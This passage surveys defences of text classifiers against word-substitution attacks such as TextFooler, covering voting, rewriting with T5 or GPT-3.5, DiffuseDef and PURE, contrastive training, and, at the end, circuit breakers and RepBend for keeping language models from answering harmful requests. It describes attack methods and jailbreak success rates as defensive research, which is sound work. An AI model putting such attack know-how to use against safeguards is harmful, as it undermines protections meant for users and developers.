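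Gietz and Kalita compare three ways of voting. In their example, which has five copies and two labels, the classifier gives the first label probabilities of 0.9, 0.76, 1, 0.81 and 0.16. Averaging gives that label a score of 0.726. Counting votes gives it 0.8, because the classifier favours it on four of the five copies. The third rule, called naive max, gives the winning label 1 and the other 0, however close the vote was. The table shows each rule's accuracy on AG News under attack. DeepWordBug is an attack that misspells words.

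| Voting rule | TextFooler, 12 candidates | TextFooler, 50 candidates | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 29.5 | 16.5 | 37.1 |
| Average | 63.9 | 53.5 | 68.9 |
| Share of votes | 76.3 | 69.3 | 79.2 |
| Winner takes all | 85.8 | 84.0 | 87.8 |

The last row is the main result, and clean accuracy hardly changes (95.6% to 95.8%, compared with 95.9% for undefended BERT). The DeepWordBug column also matters because earlier work on purifying text dealt only with word substitutions. On IMDB, the winner-takes-all rule kept 64% accuracy under TextFooler with 50 candidates, though this figure comes from only 100 reviews.

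However, the last two rules always choose the same label from the same votes, so the 15-point gap between them in the middle column cannot come from better classification. As with SAFER's majority vote, the gap arises because the last rule's scores don't change until the majority does. Gietz and Kalita draw a similar conclusion and call for attacks that can cope with majority votes.

The fairest way to compare MaskPure with the earlier method is to use averaging for both, since the earlier method already averages. On AG News, MaskPure then leads by 2 points with 12 candidates and by 19 points with 50. On IMDB with 12 candidates, it scores 73.0%, against 81.5% for the earlier method. These results give some support for using separate models, but most of MaskPure's large advantage comes from voting.

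### Rewriting the whole text

Random masks often miss the words that an attacker has changed and hit words that were fine. A model that rewrites the whole text could in principle leave the good words alone. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, train such a model, called ATINTER, to undo attacks. They start from T5, a Google model that takes a text as input and writes another, and run TextFooler on every text in the training set. An attack that makes k substitutions produces a chain of texts

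x → x̂₁ → x̂₂ → … → x̂ₖ,

and every text in the chain becomes a training example with the original x as the right answer. They include the intermediate texts because each substitution lowers the classifier's score for the correct label, even before the label flips. They also include unaltered texts paired with themselves, which teaches the model to leave ordinary input alone.

On SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, ATINTER beat the best earlier defence by more than 4 points under attack and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for that defence. It can also protect classifiers it wasn't trained to protect. A rewriter trained on film reviews raised the accuracy of a news classifier under attack by more than 10 points, which suggests that it had learned some general features of substitutions. A defender could therefore place the rewriter in front of a model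 available only through a paid interface.

ATINTER needs examples of attacks in advance, though Gupta and colleagues tested it on four attacks besides TextFooler. It also seems to work less well on long texts. When Li and colleagues tested it as a baseline for DiffuseDef, accuracy under TextFooler was 68.0% on AG News but only 25.0% on IMDB. One likely reason is that the rewriter has to reproduce a review of several hundred tokens and find every word the attack changed.

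A large language model might be able to remove the perturbation without special training. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to repair news items and film reviews that TextFooler had altered using 50 candidate replacements per word. The repairs raised BERT's accuracy from 19.4% to 81.3% on AG News and from 2.8% to 73.5% on IMDB.

Moraffah and colleagues tell the model to act as a teacher marking a quiz. They give it the altered sentence, the classifier's wrong answer and the correct label, and ask for a sentence with the same meaning that the classifier will label correctly. A defender who already knew the correct label would not need a classifier, so the 81.3% is weak evidence of how well the method would work as a defence. When they removed the instruction to aim for the correct label, accuracy on AG News was 78%. When they simply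 asked for a paraphrase and mentioned no labels, it was 52.7%.

The last figure is the most informative of the three. A simple paraphrase apparently undoes many attacks, since 52.7% is far above 19.4%. But the result is probably too favourable, because the attacks targeted the classifier alone and GPT-3.5 was added afterwards. The attacker never had to find wording that would still fool the classifier after a paraphrase, whereas Gietz and Kalita generated new attacks against each version of their defence.

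Rewriting can also change a text's meaning without anyone noticing. One news item said US consumer prices fell because a sharp rise in energy costs had reversed. TextFooler replaced "reversed" with "quashed", and GPT-3.5's rewrite says prices fell "due to a significant increase in energy costs", the opposite of the original cause. The classifier correctly labels the rewrite as business news with 99.9% confidence.

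The danger is greater when the rewriter alters the words that decide the label. *ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning, to check a text for suspicious characters, words, structure and meaning, then clean it and explain the changes. The prompt to the model doesn't reveal the correct label. On three sets of short texts, the average success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5 fell from 37.3% to 24.2%. On IMDB it fell from 38.7% to 30.1%.

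In one of their successful examples, a review praises a film, complains about its ending and finishes, "except for that, I hate the movie". The model correctly flagged "hate" as an attacker's edit, because it clashed with the rest of the review, and changed it to "love". But people do write clumsy or contradictory reviews, and a model that changes texts to make them more plausible will sometimes reverse an opinion the writer really held. Guan and colleagues measured the success rate of attacks, the overlap between cleaned and original texts, and people's ratings of the explanations, but not accuracy on unaltered texts, where such mistakes would show.

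### DiffuseDef: denoising the hidden states

Working on hidden states avoids having to choose words. This approach is modelled on the diffusion models behind many image programs, which learn to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Few researchers have tried using diffusion to protect text. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, list eighteen papers that use diffusion to attack image classifiers and only three that use it to defend text classifiers.

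DiffuseDef starts from a finished classifier. In its main version this is BERT trained with FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB that allows larger shifts. Li and colleagues freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and train one extra transformer layer that sits between the encoder and the classifier. The training uses only natural texts. For each text, they take the hidden states h after the last layer and add noise ε, which consists of random numbers from a normal distribution:

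hₜ = √ᾱₜ · h + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

The step number t sets how much noise goes in. Each step has a small noise level βₜ, which grows from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. The formula uses αₜ = 1 − βₜ and ᾱₜ = α₁ × α₂ × … × αₜ, so ᾱₜ shrinks as t grows, and the original h fades while the noise gets stronger. Li and colleagues pick t at random, up to 30 for AG News and 10 for IMDB. The new layer receives hₜ and t and has to predict ε. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction:

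L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(hₜ, t)‖²,

where ε_θ is the layer's output.

The layer can tell noise from content only if it learns roughly which hidden states natural texts produce, even though this loss doesn't refer to a manifold. If a noisy state lies slightly away from where those states usually are, the difference is most likely noise. So the layer learns part of what TMD's generator learns, without having to generate anything from scratch or sort texts into clusters.

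When a text arrives, DiffuseDef handles it as follows.

1. The encoder computes the hidden states h, once.
2. DiffuseDef makes ten copies and adds different random noise to each, using the formula above with t = 1.
3. The new layer denoises each copy in five steps, counting down from t = 5.
4. DiffuseDef averages the ten results.
5. The classifier labels the average.

Each denoising step computes

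hₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [hₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε_θ(hₜ, t)] + σₜz.

The part in square brackets subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, and the factor in front restores the scale. The last term adds a little fresh noise z, with σₜ² = βₜ, as image diffusion models do.

DiffuseDef deliberately applies one noising step but five denoising steps. With β₁ = 0.0001, the noise it adds has a size of 0.01, whereas a state at step 5 in the AG News set-up would normally contain noise of about 0.086. The layer therefore treats the states as more than eight times noisier than DiffuseDef has made them, and in effect removes more noise than was added. The hope is that this will remove the attacker's perturbation. Li and colleagues keep the number of steps low so that the result doesn't drift too far from h.

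They illustrate the effect by turning denoised hidden states back into words with BERT's own word-predicting layer. In a news item about an apology by Manchester United, an attacker had changed "Manchester United" to "Manchester Nations", which changed the label from sports to world news. After two denoising steps, the altered word still came out as "nations". After three, it came out as a stray "s", and the label was back to sports. After five, it came out as the original "united". Other words in the item turned into "the", and this also happened with the unaltered version, so denoising removes some detail even from text that hasn't been attacked. This is only one example, but the label recovered before the original word did, which suggests that removing the misleading word was enough.

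The main results follow the 2021 rules and are averages over five runs. In the QNLI dataset, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with BERT as the encoder.

| | AG News | IMDB | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, FreeLB++ | 95.0 | 94.3 | 90.3 |
| Clean accuracy, DiffuseDef | 94.8 | 94.4 | 90.3 |
| TextFooler, no defence | 10.2 | 7.7 | 21.5 |
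| TextFooler, FreeLB++ | 54.7 | 44.2 | 45.6 |
| TextFooler, DiffuseDef | 84.5 | 82.1 | 66.7 |
| BERT-Attack, FreeLB++ | 44.6 | 40.6 | 30.5 |
| BERT-Attack, DiffuseDef | 84.6 | 84.0 | 64.4 |

These gains are very large for a single added layer. On AG News under TextFooler, accuracy rises by 30 points over a base that was already among the stronger defences, to within 10 points of clean accuracy. TMD kept 50.0% on the same test in its original paper, where the undefended model was considerably stronger. The result does not depend on FreeLB++, since DiffuseDef without adversarial training still keeps 80.3%. Accuracy is lower under white-box attacks but still above the base model's.

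The defence is weakest on QNLI, where accuracy under attack is more than 23 points below clean accuracy. Whether a sentence answers a question can depend on a single detail, whereas a topic or an opinion usually shows in many words, so a method that blurs detail might help less on QNLI. Accuracy was also lowest on QNLI with RoBERTa, which kept 85.6% on AG News, 86.2% on IMDB and 64.6% on QNLI under TextFooler.

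DiffuseDef needs 267 billion arithmetic operations to process a text of 256 tokens, nearly six times the 46 billion or so that undefended BERT needs. SAFER and RanMASK, which also use ten copies, need 459 billion because they run the entire encoder on each copy. DiffuseDef runs the encoder once and repeats only the added layer. Ten copies and five denoising steps make fifty passes through that layer, which together take a little less computation than five passes through BERT. With one denoising step, the total drops to 96 billion. Training the layer takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning (six hours on one graphics card for AG News), but the main version of DiffuseDef must first be trained with FreeLB++, which takes about ten times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

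### PURE: subtracting the strongest direction

PURE, the defence by Wang and colleagues that removes the strongest direction from a text's hidden states, uses neither noise and reconstruction nor a second model. If the hidden states are the rows of a matrix X, and v is the unit vector along that direction (the top principal component), the subtraction is

X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ.

A matrix of two tokens with two numbers each shows what happens. Let the tokens be (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their strongest common direction is the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. Each token has a component of 4/√2 along it, so (Xv)vᵀ has the row (2, 2) twice. Subtracting gives

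(3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1) and (1, 3) − (2, 2) = (−1, 1).

The subtraction removes what the tokens had in common and leaves the difference between them. Suppose an attack shifts both tokens by (1, 1), to (4, 2) and (2, 4). The strongest direction stays the same, and the subtraction now removes (3, 3) from each row. The result is again (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the attack has no effect. But if the attack pushes the tokens apart instead, to (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 3.5), the result is (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5), and the whole change survives. The subtraction therefore protects only against changes along the direction it removes.

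PURE removes the strongest principal component, whereas compression methods keep the strongest components, which carry most of the variation, and discard the weak ones. BERT-whitening, for example, compresses sentence embeddings this way. Wang and colleagues argue that in BERT the strongest direction is a poor guide to meaning. The vectors of very common words such as "the" cluster around it, so it mostly reflects what almost any sentence contains, and it gives attackers a predictable direction to exploit. Other researchers had improved sentence embeddings by removing the top component computed from a whole collection of texts. PURE computes it separately for each text and removes it during fine-tuning, which lets the encoder adapt to its removal.

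The gains are real, but most attacks still succeed. Besides the short film reviews reported earlier, Wang and colleagues ran tests on five other classification datasets, including these three.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, BERT / PURE | Under TextFooler, BERT / PURE |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 97.4 / 96.8 | 25.3 / 67.9 |
| Customer reviews | 92.3 / 88.8 | 4.0 / 37.2 |
| Paraphrase pairs | 84.4 / 82.2 | 2.3 / 17.2 |

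Of the ten defences compared, PURE had the highest accuracy under TextFooler on every dataset except the paraphrase pairs, where DNE did better with 22.0%. PURE also adds little time, taking 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning and 1.1 times as long to run. Its accuracy fell by 3.5 points on unaltered customer reviews, which suggests that the strongest direction carries some useful information there.

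The subtraction is only part of the explanation. PURE also mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector, without trained weights, before averaging the vectors into one embedding. On the short film reviews under TextFooler, the subtraction alone kept 10.3%, the mixing alone 16.1%, and the two together 30.4%. The subtraction may be weaker alone because averaging can cancel the vectors out, as in the two-token example, where the average of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is (0, 0) and gives the classifier no information.

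PURE also relies on randomness. To save time, it estimates the strongest direction with a method that starts from random vectors, so the result varies slightly between runs. An exact calculation did worse, with accuracy under attack of 24.5% on the film reviews and 3.9% on the paraphrase pairs, where undefended BERT kept 2.3%. If removing that direction were what protected the model, the exact calculation should have worked at least as well. Wang and colleagues suggest that unpredictable results make attacks harder to construct. That may be right, but clean accuracy on the paraphrase pairs also fell to 75.8% with the exact method, so the model may simply have trained badly.

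PURE helps much less with Qwen2.5, a more recent model that generates text. Removing one direction raised the model's accuracy under TextFooler on the film reviews from 5.7% to 9.1% but had no effect against PWWS. Removing three directions raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%, and removing five raised it to 13.7% but lowered clean accuracy by nearly six points. Earlier research had found that a single direction dominates in models like BERT, while several directions share that role in generative models. Wang and colleagues tested no model with more than a billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method helps the large models that most people now use.

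## The case for contrastive training of text classifiers

Projection and purification defences are meant to reverse an attacker's shift of a text's embedding when the model receives the text. Contrastive training aims to prevent the shift by changing the encoder so that rewording a text hardly moves its embedding. After training, the model runs as before, with no generator and no extra copies of the text to process.

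A text's margin is the distance from its embedding F(x) to the nearest point where the classifier would switch labels. An attacker who replaces x with x′ moves the embedding by ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖, and if that is less than the margin, the label can't change. A defender can therefore reduce the movement or widen the margin. Reducing the movement alone isn't enough, because an encoder that gave every text the same embedding would reduce it to zero and be useless. Training also has to keep different texts apart.

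### The InfoNCE loss

A contrastive loss works on an anchor, a positive and some negatives. The anchor is the text in question. The positive is a text that should have nearly the same embedding, usually a reworded copy of the anchor, and the negatives are texts that should have different embeddings. The most common version is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018:

L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)) ].

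Here s₊ is the similarity between the anchor and the positive, sₖ is the similarity between the anchor and the k-th negative, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the probability of picking the positive from among the positive and the negatives, if each one's chance of being picked is proportional to its exponential. With τ = 0.5 and two negatives, training might change the figures as follows.

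| | Similarity to positive | Similarity to negatives | Exponentials | Probability of positive | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.2 | 4.95; 3.32, 1.49 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| After | 0.95 | 0.3, 0.1 | 6.69; 1.82, 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

(Picking at random among the three would give a loss of log 3, or 1.10.)

The loss pushes each negative away with a force proportional to that negative's share of the total. In the first row, the negative with similarity 0.6 gets 2.2 times the push of the one with similarity 0.2. At a temperature of 0.07, it would get about 300 times the push. A low temperature concentrates training on the negatives closest to the anchor, so the result depends heavily on which texts the defender uses as close negatives. The formula doesn't specify these texts, and the methods below differ mainly in how they choose positives and negatives.

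### Using an attack to write the positives

The encoder usually maps a random rewording close to the original, so it learns little from it. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a white-box attack on the contrastive loss to look for the rewording that the current encoder handles worst, and uses that rewording as a "hard positive". For a text with vector z, the attack works as follows:

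1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z. This gives the direction v in which moving z raises the loss fastest.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to each word's input vector, and choose the word with the largest one.
3. Ask BERT for up to 25 words that fit in that place. Drop any whose similarity to the original word is below 0.5 in the synonym-adjusted word vectors that TextFooler also uses.
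4. Try each remaining candidate, measure how far it moves z along v, and keep the one that moves it farthest.
5. Repeat with another word, up to 10 times (15 for IMDB), without changing more than a fifth of the text.

Only movement along v counts in the fourth step. If v points along the first axis, a candidate that shifts z by (0.5, 0.1) beats one that shifts it by (0.3, 0.9), although the second shift is longer.

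The method needs no labels, since every other text serves as a negative. Meng and colleagues keep a queue of about 32,000 recently encoded texts as negatives. Because the encoder changes during training, vectors from many steps ago would no longer match its current output, so they encode the queue with a second copy of the encoder whose weights slowly follow the first's. They compute the loss on the output of a small extra network, which they later discard, so that the loss doesn't remove information the classifier will need from the embedding. They then fine-tune the model on labelled texts.

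The experiments used BERT on AG News, Yelp, IMDB and DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia entries in 14 categories. The table gives TextFooler's success rate, the share of correctly classified texts whose label it flipped, so lower is better. Back-translation creates the positive example by translating a text into another language and back. Adversarial training fine-tunes the model on newly attacked texts with their labels.

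| Training | AG News | Yelp | IMDB | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 94.3 | 99.0 | 79.3 |
| Contrastive, back-translated positives | 84.6 | 91.6 | 96.6 | 76.8 |
| Contrastive, hard positives | 80.7 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 74.5 |
| Adversarial training only | 25.1 | 52.4 | 75.3 | 16.5 |
| Hard positives, then adversarial training | 23.5 | 50.1 | 74.4 | 14.8 |

Hard positives do better than back-translated ones on every dataset, and clean accuracy hardly changes. But most attacks still succeed. On AG News, the contrastive stage raises accuracy under attack from about 12% to about 18%, while adversarial training raises it to about 71%. Adding the contrastive stage to adversarial training lowers the attacks' success rate in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack Meng and colleagues tried, but never by more than 3.3 points.

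The best argument for the method is that it needs no labels, so a defender could in principle run it on any amount of text. Meng and colleagues tested this by using DBpedia for the contrastive stage and IMDB for fine-tuning. TextFooler's success rate on IMDB fell from 99.0% to 95.7%, compared with 87.8% when both stages used IMDB. (Their text reports a fall from 98.7% to 92.3%, but those are the figures for their own attack.) They lacked the computing power to test whether a much larger collection would make up the difference, and the question remains open.

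Two of their side experiments are more revealing than the main table. In the first, they gave the model trained with hard positives AG News texts that TextFooler had altered to fool ordinary BERT. These texts fooled the model only 19.7% of the time, but TextFooler succeeded 80.7% of the time when it attacked the model directly. Testing a defence on a fixed set of texts altered to fool another model can therefore make it look far stronger than it is.

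In the second, they measured how far an attack moves the embedding. On AG News, the average distance between a text and its attacked version fell from 2.4 to 1.8 after contrastive training, while the distance between unrelated texts stayed at about 4, which is consistent with the theory. But adversarial training alone reduced the distance between a text and its attacked version to 0.7, and adding the contrastive stage left it at 0.7. Evidently, training a classifier to label attacked texts correctly moves their embeddings closer to those of the originals even without a contrastive loss.

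### CARL and word reconstruction

Qiu, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *Improving Gradient-based Adversarial Training for Text Classification by Contrastive Learning and Auto-Encoder*, perturb word vectors instead of words. They start from FreeLB, which uses worst-case shifts, and argue that its classification loss trains the classifier to cope with a shift without requiring the encoder to resist it. They propose two additions to FreeLB.

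The first is Contrastive Adversarial Representation Learning (CARL). For each training text, the encoder produces one embedding from the original word vectors and another from the shifted ones. CARL uses each in turn as the anchor and the other as its positive. The negatives are texts with a different label, so CARL needs labelled data, but it avoids a weakness of the method by Meng and colleagues. On a two-label dataset such as IMDB, their method pushes each review away from all the others, even though about half of them share its label.

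CARL draws 16,000 to 20,000 negatives for each text. Encoding that many at every step would be far too slow, so Qiu and colleagues store an original and a perturbed embedding for every training text. Each time a text appears in training, they update its stored embeddings by averaging them with the new ones. They add the contrastive loss only after several thousand steps, because the embeddings are too noisy at first for the comparison to be useful.

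The second addition, Reconstruction from Adversarial Representations (RAR), works like an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. RAR predicts every original word of the text from the hidden states that the shifted vectors produce. The total loss is the classification loss plus 0.1 times the reconstruction loss. Qiu and colleagues noticed that the shifts are usually largest on a sentence's key words, and a model that can still recognise those words should not misread the sentence. DiffuseDef also recovers clean content from perturbed states, but it does so at test time, while RAR is used only during training.

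The experiments used ALBERT, a compact version of BERT. In clean accuracy across four datasets, CARL beat FreeLB by 0.4 to 1.2 points and RAR beat it by 0.5 to 0.9. The AG News models were then tested against k-PGD, a white-box attack that takes several gradient steps on the word vectors while keeping the total shift below a set size. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | No attack | Shift up to 0.02 | Up to 0.075 | Up to 0.1 |
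|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 89.90 | 86.6 | 72.60 | 70.2 |
| FreeLB | 90.85 | 88.8 | 80.25 | 78.0 |
| CARL | 92.05 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 80.1 |
| RAR | 91.75 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 78.6 |

The results support a weaker claim than Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that both additions make the model more robust. CARL leads FreeLB by 1.2 points with no attack and by 1.2 and 1.15 points under the two weaker attacks, so in those three conditions it is simply the more accurate model. Its lead widens only under the largest shift, to 2.1 points. RAR's lead is no bigger under the two stronger attacks than on clean texts.

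They also found a result that doesn't fit the geometric argument well. Under attack, RAR's embeddings moved less than CARL's (5.1 against 5.3 on average, and 8.4 for plain ALBERT), yet CARL was more accurate. They suggest this is because CARL's task is more like classification, since both operate on the whole sentence. A short move straight towards the decision boundary reduces the margin more than a longer move parallel to it, and a loss based only on distance doesn't account for direction.

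None of this involved an attack that changes words, so the table above doesn't show how well the models resist one. Some of the shifts correspond to real substitutions. When Qiu and colleagues used RAR to turn perturbed states back into words, "intermittent" became "occasional" in one film review, and the new sentence fooled ordinary ALBERT. But resistance to shifted vectors is a poor guide to resistance to TextFooler. When Wang and Lin (2025) trained BERT on k-PGD perturbations in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, its accuracy under TextFooler on short film reviews rose only from 6.6% to 8.7%. FreeLB has done much better against word substitutions on AG News, so the benefit may depend heavily on the dataset.

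### When a small edit changes the meaning

Every method so far teaches the encoder that small edits don't matter, but some small edits change the correct label. *CLINE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller". Changing "ultimately" to "lastly" wrongly turned BERT's prediction positive. Changing "unsatisfying" to "satisfying" should have turned it positive, but BERT still predicted negative. Both edits replace one word, so no rule based on the number of changed words can distinguish them.

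Embeddings don't separate synonym edits from antonym edits well either. Wang and colleagues took 9,626 sentences from film reviews and made two versions of each, one with a synonym and one with an antonym. In BERT's embeddings, the synonym version was closer to the original in only 42.4% of cases, less often than chance. An encoder that learns to ignore every change within a certain distance of a sentence will therefore often ignore a change that reverses its meaning.

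The hard positives of Meng and colleagues show how this can enter the training data. In one example, the attack changed a report that two insurance underwriters "pleaded guilty" to misdemeanours so that they "testified guilty" to violations, and the loss then pulled the representations of the two versions together. This hardly matters for sorting news into four topics, but a classifier of court reports would have learned to ignore the difference between a plea and testimony.

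In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) measured the effect directly. They attacked models by substituting synonyms, which should not change the label, and separately by substituting a single antonym, which usually should. The antonym attack succeeds when the model keeps its original prediction. They used two tasks that depend on exact meaning, MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and QQP, where it decides whether two questions have the same meaning. The table gives the attacks' success rates against BERT, so lower is better in every column.

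| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonym | QQP, synonyms | QQP, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| Balanced, triplet loss | 25.7 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

SAFER, which trains on random synonym swaps, gives the best protection against synonyms but makes the model worse at noticing antonyms. The damage is larger with RoBERTa on MNLI, where the antonym figure rises from 55.9% to 67.2%. SAFER drew its synonyms from the same list as the attacker here, so its synonym figures overstate its protection. A2T, a form of ordinary adversarial training, lowers the synonym figures without raising the antonym ones, and for QQP it lowers both. Protecting against synonyms therefore doesn't always make a model worse at noticing antonyms. Whether it does probably depends on how many harmless-looking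 edits the training treats as harmless without checking.

The last row is Chen and colleagues' own method. Each training text x comes with a synonym version x_s and an antonym version x_a, and the loss is

max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)),

where d is a distance between embeddings. The loss reaches zero only when the antonym version is farther from x than the synonym version is, by at least m. This cuts the antonym attack's success on QQP by almost two thirds and costs nothing in clean accuracy. The model is also less robust to synonyms than SAFER's, and Chen and colleagues present it openly as a compromise. The antonym figures shouldn't fall to zero in any case, because some swaps leave the right answer unchanged. If "the weather is great, we should go out" becomes "the weather is bad, we should go out", the speaker still wants to go out.

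CLINE applies the same idea before the model has a task. Wang and colleagues continue RoBERTa's original training on books and Wikipedia, and give each passage one positive and one negative. The positive replaces about 40% of the tokens with synonyms, broader terms or other forms of the same word. The negative replaces about 20% with antonyms or random words, so that a fictional superhero becomes a "real-life" one. The contrastive term is InfoNCE with a single negative and no temperature:

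L = −log [ exp(h·h_s) / (exp(h·h_s) + exp(h·h_a)) ],

where h, h_s and h_a are the embeddings of the passage and its two versions. The model also has to fill masked words, as before, and to spot which tokens someone has replaced.

CLINE tests sensitivity with contrast sets, in which people have edited test texts slightly so that the right answer changes. A model passes an item only if it gets both the original and the edited text right. CLINE's method raised RoBERTa's score from 65.0% to 72.2% on a set of claims and opinions about them, from 43.9% to 47.8% on yes/no questions about a passage, and by about 1.4 points on IMDB and on a set of inference problems. When random sentences replaced the constructed negatives, the score on claims and opinions fell to 65.9%. So most of the gain comes from the choice of negatives, as the theory of the loss would suggest.

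The evidence on robustness is much thinner. CLINE raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.8 points on a fixed set of texts altered by TextFooler. In the experiment by Meng and colleagues, a model that withstood four fifths of such ready-made texts was fooled by four fifths of fresh attacks, so gains this small on a fixed set are almost no evidence of how CLINE would fare against a live attacker. CLINE's embeddings also remain far from ideal. In the test with 9,626 sentences, a version built on BERT put the synonym closer 58.0% of the time, but the RoBERTa version, averaging its token vectors, did so only 42.8% of the time, up from 42.5%. CLINE is a good answer to the objection that contrastive training must make a model less sensitive to meaning, but it has hardly been tested as a defence against word substitution.

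### Contrastive defences since 2025

More recent work has mostly kept the contrastive loss and improved the examples. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to write negatives by changing the words that decide the label, and makes positives by blanking out words that don't affect it. One test uses sexist sentences that people had rewritten to be inoffensive. Ordinary RoBERTa classified 49.2% of the rewritten sentences correctly. Contrastive training that only pulls together texts with the same label reduced this to 22.6%, and SALAD raised it to 88.5%. Training on human-written rewrites without a contrastive loss reached 91.8%, so good negatives seem to matter more than the loss that uses them. These tests included no word-substitution attack.

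Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, train a detector of machine-written text from as few as 32 examples. They argue that InfoNCE becomes brittle here, because it needs many informative negatives and a small batch doesn't contain them. Their loss looks at one text and its rewrite at a time. If the two have the same label, it penalises a cosine similarity c below a set level, and if they have different labels, it penalises c above another level:

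max(0, (1 − δ_same) − c) for the same label, max(0, c − δ_diff) for different labels.

Throughout training, a language model generates new rewrites of human and machine texts that are meant to pass as human-written. Every rewrite is labelled machine-written, so it forms a positive pair with its source if the source is machine text and a negative pair if the source is human text. Four attacks, including paraphrasing and back-translation, succeeded against the system 10.0% of the time on average, 3.7 percentage points less than against the best competing method in each setting. This result reflects the whole system rather than contrastive training alone, and the fresh rewrites may account for much of it.

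Two other projects apply the idea to models other than classifiers. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) describes training Llama 3 so that its middle layer represents a garbled instruction much as it represents the clean one. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) concerns the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches captions to images. Changing a single character in a caption can turn the name of one object into the name of another, and restricting the training edits to ones that keep the meaning proved especially useful.

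The 2021 results have had little re-testing. Wang and Lin's benchmark covers seven defences, including FreeLB, but none is contrastive. Attacks have also become stronger. The evolutionary search in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) lowers accuracy further than BAE, one of the four attacks that Meng and colleagues used, though it changes almost twice as many words and needs almost twice as many queries. Most of TextFooler's attacks already succeeded against the 2021 contrastive models that had no adversarial training, so a stronger search is unlikely to make these models look more robust.

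## Contrastive training of large language models against harmful requests

Attacks on a classifier try to change its label, but a large language model writes free text, and the attacker usually wants it to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The model is robust if no wording of a harmful request gets a useful harmful answer. Contrastive training can serve this aim by keeping the model's hidden states during harmful exchanges apart from those during benign ones, instead of pulling together the embeddings of two versions of a text.

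In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025) call a request and its response harmful if the content breaks the developer's rules and the response is correct and informative. By that definition, a garbled answer to a dangerous question is not harmful, which matters a good deal for their results. They work on hidden states because these should represent the same harmful content in much the same way across languages and formats.

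### Circuit breakers and RepBend

Two earlier defences also define their losses on hidden states. Let b and b′ be the hidden states of the original and defended models on a benign exchange, and let u and u′ be their hidden states on a harmful exchange.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, minimise

L = w₁‖b′ − b‖ + w₂ max(0, cos(u′, u)).

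The first term keeps benign states where they were, so the model still behaves normally. The second turns each harmful state away from its old direction. At the start of training, u′ equals u and their cosine similarity is 1. The term reaches zero when the two are at right angles, and the maximum keeps it at zero if they turn further apart. The weight w₁ starts at zero and grows, so training first disrupts the harmful states and then puts increasing emphasis on preserving the benign ones.

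The training is meant to make a model break off into refusal or nonsense when it begins a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues argue that this should work against unseen attacks, because a defender has to cover only the harmful outputs, not every input that could lead to them. They had to delete the requests from many training examples and keep only the harmful answers, since Llama 3 would otherwise have been in a refusing state. The average attack success rate on Llama 3 8B across ten test conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the model's conversation score hardly changed.

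RepBend, by Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, has four terms:

L = ½‖b′ − b‖ − α‖u′ − u‖ − β · S + γ · KL.

The first term again holds benign states in place, and the second pushes harmful states away from their old positions, using distance instead of angle. S is the average cosine similarity among the new states on harmful requests. Raising it makes these states point in a similar direction, so the model refuses uniformly instead of giving a different odd reply each time. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' output probabilities on benign text.

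The second term has no lower bound, so moving u′ further away can always reduce the loss. Whoever trains the model therefore has to stop at the right moment and balance the weights by hand. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to those weights and can produce gibberish.

### The triplet loss

The triplet loss, which Chen and colleagues used to separate synonyms from antonyms, avoids this problem by comparing two distances. For an anchor a, a positive p and a negative n,

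L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m).

Suppose the anchor is 0.4 from the positive and 0.7 from the negative, and the margin m is 0.5. The loss is 0.4 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.2. The negative is already farther away than the positive, but by only 0.3 instead of the required 0.5. Once training widens the gap by another 0.2, the loss is zero and training stops pushing the negative away.

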